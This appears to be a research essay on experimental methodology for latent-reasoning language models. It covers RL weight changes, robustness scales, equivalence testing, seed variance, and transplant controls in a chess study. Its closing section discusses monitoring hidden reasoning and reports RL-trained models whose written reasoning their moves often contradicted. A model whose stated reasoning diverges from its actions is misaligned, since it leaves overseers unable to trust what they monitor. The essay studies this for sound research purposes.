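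With 100 cases, the ablation could have missed a small effect. Even if all the changed answers went in the same direction, a standard paired test would require at least six changes for the effect to be significant. The result also doesn't directly contradict Shi and colleagues' result, because they chose features by how active they were on certain problems, not by their specificity. But it shows why their ablation needs a random control.

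### Where the weights change

Kshirsagar compared the weights of the chess model before and after RL. The MLPs accounted for 86.2% of the total change, measured as the sum of squared differences, and attention accounted for 13.8%. This is close to proportional, since the MLPs hold about 81% of the weights that RL could change, based on Qwen3-14B's published dimensions. The change was much more disproportionate in the MLPs' gate matrices, which control how strongly each MLP neuron responds. They hold about 27% of the weights that RL could change but accounted for 56.5% of the total change.

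The change to each matrix was also simple. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into separate directions, each with a strength σ. If pᵢ is direction i's share of the total squared strength, then

effective rank = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

Two equally strong directions give an effective rank of 2, and a 90–10 split between them gives 1.22. Kshirsagar found a mean effective rank of 2.5 across the model's 280 matrices. The highest possible value was 32, because the change in each matrix is the difference between two LoRA updates with at most 16 directions each. In the matrix that changed most, one direction accounted for 89% of the change.

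Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that a few directions dominate RL updates even when LoRA doesn't limit the updates' rank (*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*). For each matrix, they kept only the strongest direction of the change (a rank-1 update), scaled it up to the size of the whole change, and added it to the base model. The resulting models reached, on average, 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy. SFT and distillation needed more directions to achieve their gains, and their updates were 10 to 100 times larger than RL's.

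Cai and colleagues say this recovers over 99% of the improvement, but they measure the ratio of final scores. If a base model scored 60% and the trained model 80%, a rank-1 version with 99% of the final score would get 79.2%, recovering 96% of the improvement. The share would be lower if the improvement were smaller. The scaling also makes the chosen direction stronger than it was in the original update. Even so, the result suggests that one direction per matrix is enough for most of the gain.

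#### Small changes with wide effects

A rank-1 update can still affect many components. If it has strength σ, input direction v and output direction u, it changes the matrix's output for an input x by

σ(v · x)u

Every input with a component along v therefore produces additional output along u. This can happen at every position in the text, and it can change what all later blocks compute even if their own weights stay the same. A model also has hundreds of matrices, each with its own update.

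A small change can also determine whether a model still answers correctly when noise disrupts part of its computation. Suppose a latent thought adds 4 to the right answer's lead, while a direct route from the prompt subtracts 0.5. The lead is 3.5, but if noise removes the thought's contribution, it falls to −0.5 and the model answers incorrectly. Now suppose RL raises the direct route's contribution by 1, to 0.5. The thought still adds 4, but the lead is now 4.5 normally and 0.5 with noise, so the model answers correctly with or without the thought's contribution.

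A similarly small change to the weights that read the thought could instead reduce the thought's contribution. We can't tell these cases apart from the size and rank of an update. Kshirsagar proposes copying the strongest directions into the chess model from before RL to see whether that model then makes more legal moves, but hasn't run the test. Damaging the latent thoughts again after the copy would show whether those directions also make the model more robust.

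### Has anyone measured how the damage changes?

Two of these studies measured the damage from an intervention both with and without RL. Kshirsagar replaced latent thoughts and found greater robustness mainly when the replacements were zeros. Rojas Nunez and colleagues intervened on single attention heads and found a similar pattern of damage in the original and RL models. Zhang, Hao and colleagues only estimated the effect of removing connections, and Shi and colleagues zeroed features in the RL models but not in the base models. None of these studies compared removing components separately with removing them together, before and after RL, so they can't show whether later components got better at self-repair or the model gained a parallel route.

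## What can a before-and-after comparison show about training?

In the chess study, replacing the latent thoughts with zeros cut legal moves from 48 to 1 before reinforcement learning (RL) and from 58 to 9 after it. Three common scales for measuring these losses lead to different conclusions about whether RL made the model more robust.

| Scale | Before RL | After RL | Legal moves expected after RL if robustness had not changed |
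|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 48 − 1 = 47 | 58 − 9 = 49 | 11 |
| Retention ratio | 1/48 = 0.021 | 9/58 = 0.155 | 1.2 |
| Fall in log-odds | 4.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Before RL they fell from ln(48/52), or −0.08, to ln(1/99), or −4.60. After RL they fell from 0.32 to −2.31. The model played 9 legal moves with zeros after RL. If robustness had not changed, the raw loss would predict slightly more legal moves than that, and the other two scales would predict far fewer.

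Comparing raw losses assumes that damage removes a fixed number of successes, but a model can't lose more successes than it has. Before RL, zeros removed 47 of the model's 48 legal moves, so it could not have lost 49. Kshirsagar defends the retention ratio on the grounds that the later model starts with more legal moves, so it can lose more and still keep a larger share. The study also tested raw losses and found no significant gain in robustness for removal, padding or zeros (one-sided p = 0.22, 0.17 and 0.66).

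Using the retention ratio assumes that each success survives with a fixed probability and that a completely broken model scores zero. On a two-choice puzzle, a broken model scores about 50%. A model that falls from 90% to 50% has a ratio of 0.56, and one that falls from 60% to 50% has a ratio of 0.83, although both are now guessing. Subtracting the guessing rate from each score first gives both models a ratio of zero.

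Log-odds are the most suitable scale if damage reduces the right answer's lead by a fixed amount. But when counts are very small, a difference of one or two can change the log-odds a lot. If the model had played 3 legal moves instead of 1 with zeros before RL, the log-odds would have fallen by 3.4 instead of 4.5.

For the chess model, the ratio is the most reasonable choice because the two starting scores differ and zeros lowered the first one almost to the minimum. A researcher should still choose the scale before seeing the results, and report the raw counts as Kshirsagar did.

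### Comparing two p-values

When padding replaced the thoughts, the model did better after RL on all three scales. It lost 5 legal moves, compared with 9 before RL. The loss was statistically significant before RL (p = 0.023) but not after (p = 0.27), which might seem to show that RL made the model more robust to padding.

However, neither p-value compares the two checkpoints. The p-values imply that each loss has a standard error of roughly 4 moves. The losses also differ by 4 moves, but the standard error of that difference is about √(4² + 4²) = 5.7, so a difference that large could easily arise by chance. Kshirsagar's direct comparison is consistent with this: the retention ratio rose by 0.101, but the 95% confidence interval, from −0.052 to 0.256, includes zero.

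Removing the thoughts caused a loss of 4 percentage points before RL and 2 after. Only the smaller loss was significant (p = 0.021, compared with p = 0.39 before RL), because Kshirsagar measured it on 1,000 boards instead of 100. Comparing the p-values alone could therefore mislead in the opposite direction, by suggesting that RL had made the model more reliant on its thoughts.

### What does it take to show no difference?

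Kshirsagar also claims that neither checkpoint relies on the content of its thoughts, partly because noise made no significant difference to legal moves. But a test that finds no significant difference may have had too few boards to detect one. A claim of no difference needs support from an equivalence test. Singh (2026) applies this kind of test to models compressed to save memory in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*.

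The researcher first declares a margin m, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. She then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss as large as m and the other to rule out a gain as large as m. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and +m. If the true difference is zero, the number of test items she needs for an 80% chance of success is

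n = d × ((1.645 + 0.842)/m)²

where d is the share of items that one run gets right and the other gets wrong. Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of items.

In the larger chess test, the model's own thoughts and noise gave different results on legality for 54 of the 1,000 boards, so d is 0.054. At that rate, a margin of 2 percentage points would need about 835 boards. Noise lowered the score by 1.2 points, with a 90% interval from a loss of about 2.4 points to no loss. The result shows equivalence within 3 points but not within 2, even though the test used more than 835 boards. For the average vector, the interval runs from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 0.5, so equivalence holds within 1 point. These are only illustrations, because Kshirsagar set no margin in advance, and anyone can find a margin that works after seeing the data.

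The checkpoint from before RL was tested on only 100 boards. Even with the same rate of disagreement, a test of that size could reliably rule out only differences larger than about 6 points. The evidence that the model could do without the content of its thoughts is therefore much weaker for this checkpoint, which matters most for the claim that RL didn't change whether the model needed that content.

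Such claims seldom meet this standard. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had declared a numerical margin beforehand. Models with equal scores can also differ in which questions they answer correctly. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of the 1,707 comparisons that Singh collected, and in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right.

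### More test items don't replace more training runs

Testing on more boards gives a more precise comparison of two particular checkpoints, but it doesn't show whether another RL run would produce the same change. Kshirsagar computed confidence intervals by resampling boards and acknowledges that they don't measure variation between training runs, because the study trained each checkpoint once.

Scores can vary widely between training runs that differ only in random seed, which sets the order of the data and some of the starting weights. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek with three different seeds. The runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than every effect of data and training method they had been trying to explain.

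Results vary much less between runs in other setups. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models to write code with RL, the standard deviation across three seeds was below 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and about 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. The variation can also depend on the checkpoint where RL starts. *PRIOR* (2026) reports three GRPO runs from each of two versions of the same vision-language model. The standard deviation was 0.19 points for one version and 1.08 for the other.

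A researcher therefore has to measure the variation between runs in her own setup to know how many runs she needs. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, calculates that with a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 16 runs per group, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 99. The same formula applies to measures of robustness. If the chess model's retention ratio under zeros had a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, detecting a true increase of 0.134 would take about nine independent runs at each stage.

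Repeating only the RL stage would partly test whether the result holds across training runs, but every run would start from the same earlier checkpoint, with the same latent thoughts. The result might not hold for a model that had learned different thoughts, so the latent training needs to be repeated too.

### What else could make a model more robust after RL?

If repeated runs confirm that a model keeps more of its score under damage after RL than before, at least five changes could explain this, and several may happen together.

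| What may have changed | Why the score holds up better | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A wider gap between the first and second choice | The same internal disturbance flips fewer answers | Measure the gap, and how far the damage moves it, before and after RL |
| Better output format | Damage makes fewer answers unreadable | Supply the format, so that every output contains an answer |
| More training of any kind | Extra updates make the network less fragile | Continue SFT for the same number of steps, and run RL with random rewards |
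| A real backup route | Another part of the network supplies the answer | Damage the thoughts and the suspected route separately and together, at both checkpoints |
| Less reading of the content | The damage removes something that no longer affects the answer | Compare donor-following rates at both checkpoints |

#### A wider gap

Suppose the model's chosen answer leads the next one by 2 logits, and noise moves that lead up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2. Noise then flips about 16% of answers. If RL raises the lead to 4 and the noise stays the same, only about 2% flip, even though the model uses its thoughts as much as before and has no new way of recovering from damage.

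RL often favours answers that a model already tends to give. In one of Verma's experiments, accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two points after RL, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three points. A wider gap could also explain why noise changed fewer of the chess model's moves after RL.

The researcher needs to measure how far the noise moves the gap as well as the size of the gap. If RL doubled every logit, the gap would double, but noise would also move it twice as far, so just as many answers would flip.

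#### Better format

Kirouane and Petrocheilos also trained one of their Greek models with RL. The share of answers that skipped the requested format fell from 24% to 2.5%. It hardly changed in a control run with random rewards, so the improvement came from the reward rather than the extra updates.

After RL, the chess model's losses under zeros came mostly from unreadable outputs. To control for this, a researcher could supply the start of the answer at both checkpoints and restrict the model to well-formed moves, legal or not.

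A change in format can also distort tests of written reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) examines models that decide whether to intervene in a situation. Cutting their reasoning short changed many decisions, partly because this disrupted the format. A comparison with neutral filler text showed that the content itself had a modest but statistically reliable effect. The same pattern appeared in models trained with RL, although the size of the effect varied between independent runs.

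#### More training

A model may become less fragile through further training, whether or not that training uses a reward. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi tested a distilled model, which had learned by imitation, and it seemed to withstand damaged reasoning better than an ordinary one. To test this in chess, a researcher could take the checkpoint from before RL and continue SFT for 150 steps on the same positions. The same number of steps may not change the weights by the same amount, though, and SFT moved them much further than RL did in tests by Cai and colleagues. The researcher should therefore also compare the SFT and RL models when their weights have changed by similar amounts.

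Another useful control is RL without thought positions. This run would start from the same checkpoint and use the same reward, boards and number of steps, but the researcher would remove the four latent positions during training and restore them only for the final tests. If replacing the latent thoughts with zeros hurt this model no more than it hurt the original, this model's robustness couldn't have come from practising with latent thoughts during RL.

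#### Backup or disuse?

When a model can still see the whole question, it is hard to tell whether it has a backup route or is reading less. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) tested UniVLR, a model that reasons about images, by replacing its latent states with states from a blank image, states from an example with a different answer, or noise of the same length. Accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point. The researchers note that the model still had the original image and text, so the test couldn't rule out a route that bypassed the latent states.

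Blocking that route would show whether the latent states can support the answer, and blocking it both before and after RL would show whether this had changed. A claim that the donor-following rate stayed the same would need its own equivalence test.

### Could the thoughts matter only during training?

Kshirsagar concludes that latent reasoning mainly shapes a model's weights during training, and that the model doesn't need to read its thoughts afterwards. Part of this is true by definition, because training changes only the weights, so any lasting improvement must be in them. An experiment needs to test whether training *with latent thoughts* produces better weights than the same training without them.

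If training with latent thoughts improves the model itself, that model should outperform an otherwise identical one trained without them. It should also keep that advantage when a researcher removes its thoughts at test time. The chess interventions address only the second prediction.

On ProsQA, Aswal and colleagues found that a GPT-2 model trained to reason in words scored 79.0%, while Coconut scored about 98% with or without its latent thoughts, so its training produced a benefit that lasted after the thoughts were removed. But the filler control scored over 95% either way, so most of the benefit seems to come from the staged training, which gradually removes written steps. The latent thoughts seem to add at most a few points. On arithmetic, Coconut lost most of its accuracy without its thoughts, so their presence at test time clearly matters there, beyond any effect they had on the weights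 during training.

The chess study has no control like this. Its closest comparison is the model that was trained with RL while reasoning entirely in words, but that training run also differed in several other ways.

| | RL with reasoning in words | RL with latent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | After SFT | After SFT and latent training |
| RL steps | 500 | 150 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
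| Legal moves before RL | 38 | 48 |
| Legal moves after RL | 52 | 61 |

RL added 13 legal moves for the latent model and 14 for the other model. The latent model was already 10 ahead before RL and finished 9 ahead. Its initial lead could come from the latent thoughts, the additional imitation training, or having two fewer sections to write.

A matched control would start from the same SFT checkpoint and receive the same amount of further imitation training, with filler tokens in place of the two missing sections. It would then get the same 150 RL steps at the same learning rate. If it also reached about 61 legal moves, the latent thoughts would have contributed nothing that filler tokens couldn't. If it fell well short, and the latent model kept its lead with its thoughts removed, Kshirsagar's account would be much better supported.

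### Moving the weight change to another checkpoint

A researcher can also test what RL taught a model by copying the weight change into a different checkpoint:

new weights = recipient's weights + α × (weights after RL − weights before RL)

Setting α to 1 copies the whole change, and smaller values copy a fraction of it. *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* (2026) uses a version of this method to separate what a model learned during RL from weight differences that existed before it, then moves the RL part into another model. *Learning to Foresee* (2026) varies α from 0 to 1 on the original base model.

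Copying the whole change back into the chess checkpoint from before RL would only recreate the model after RL. The SFT checkpoint, which had never learned to use latent thoughts, would make a more informative recipient. Three of the four combinations already exist:

| Starting weights | Legal moves without the RL change | Legal moves with the RL change |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 38 | Not tested |
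| SFT and latent training | 48 | 61 |

If the effects of latent training and RL are additive, the missing model should play about 51 legal moves while reasoning in words. It should also make far fewer false claims of checkmate than the SFT checkpoint, which made 28. That result would show that the RL change improves play in a model without latent thoughts.

If the copied change didn't improve the model, the result would be harder to interpret. The change might depend on latent thoughts, or it might not work when added to weights other than those RL started from. As a positive control, the researcher could copy the change into a second latent model trained from a different seed. If it failed there too, the problem would probably be the copying method. The researcher could also copy in a random change of the same size, to check that any improvement didn't come from disturbing the weights in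 general.

The reverse transplant would test robustness. The researcher would take the change from the run that reasoned in words, add it to the latent checkpoint from before RL, and replace the latent thoughts with zeros. If the zeros then did less harm, RL could produce this robustness without involving latent thoughts.

The two weight changes are nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of 0.052 over the first 27 layers and −0.011 over the last 13. Kshirsagar regards the small positive value as a sign that the changes partly overlap, since unrelated changes should be even closer to zero. But different weight changes can have the same effect on a model's behaviour, so only the transplant would show whether these do.

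Copying part of the change could show whether better play and greater robustness have the same source. If legal moves rose at a small value of α but robustness appeared only near α = 1, different parts of the change would probably be responsible. One could also copy only the strongest directions, as Kshirsagar proposes. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes a way to do this during training. Every ten steps, the researchers keep only the strongest direction of the accumulated change in each matrix and continue training from there. Running the zero test on such a model would show whether its robustness depends on the discarded directions.

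### Monitoring intermediate reasoning

Some developers want to monitor a model's intermediate reasoning for errors or signs of harmful behaviour. Latent reasoning makes this harder because it removes the written steps people could read. Aswal and colleagues note that written reasoning still offers useful signals, despite doubts about how faithfully it reflects what a model does. They recommend treating latent thoughts as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation". Kshirsagar adds that whether latent thoughts hold readable content that affects the answer seems to depend on the task and training method, so a monitoring tool that works on one model may fail on another.

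A robustness score can't show whether a particular model's reasoning is worth monitoring. A model with a high score may still follow its reasoning when the reasoning is intact, so the reasoning can still be relevant. A low score may only mean that the damage broke the answer's format, so it doesn't establish that the reasoning is trustworthy.

After Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained their model with a reward for accuracy alone, 98.2% of its reasoning was still in Greek, so its users could still read it. This figure doesn't measure how much the reasoning influenced the answer. In the chess experiments by Kim and colleagues, models trained with an answer-only reward wrote readable reasoning that their moves often contradicted. After each round of RL, a developer who relies on a monitor would therefore need to repeat the tests that change the content of the reasoning.
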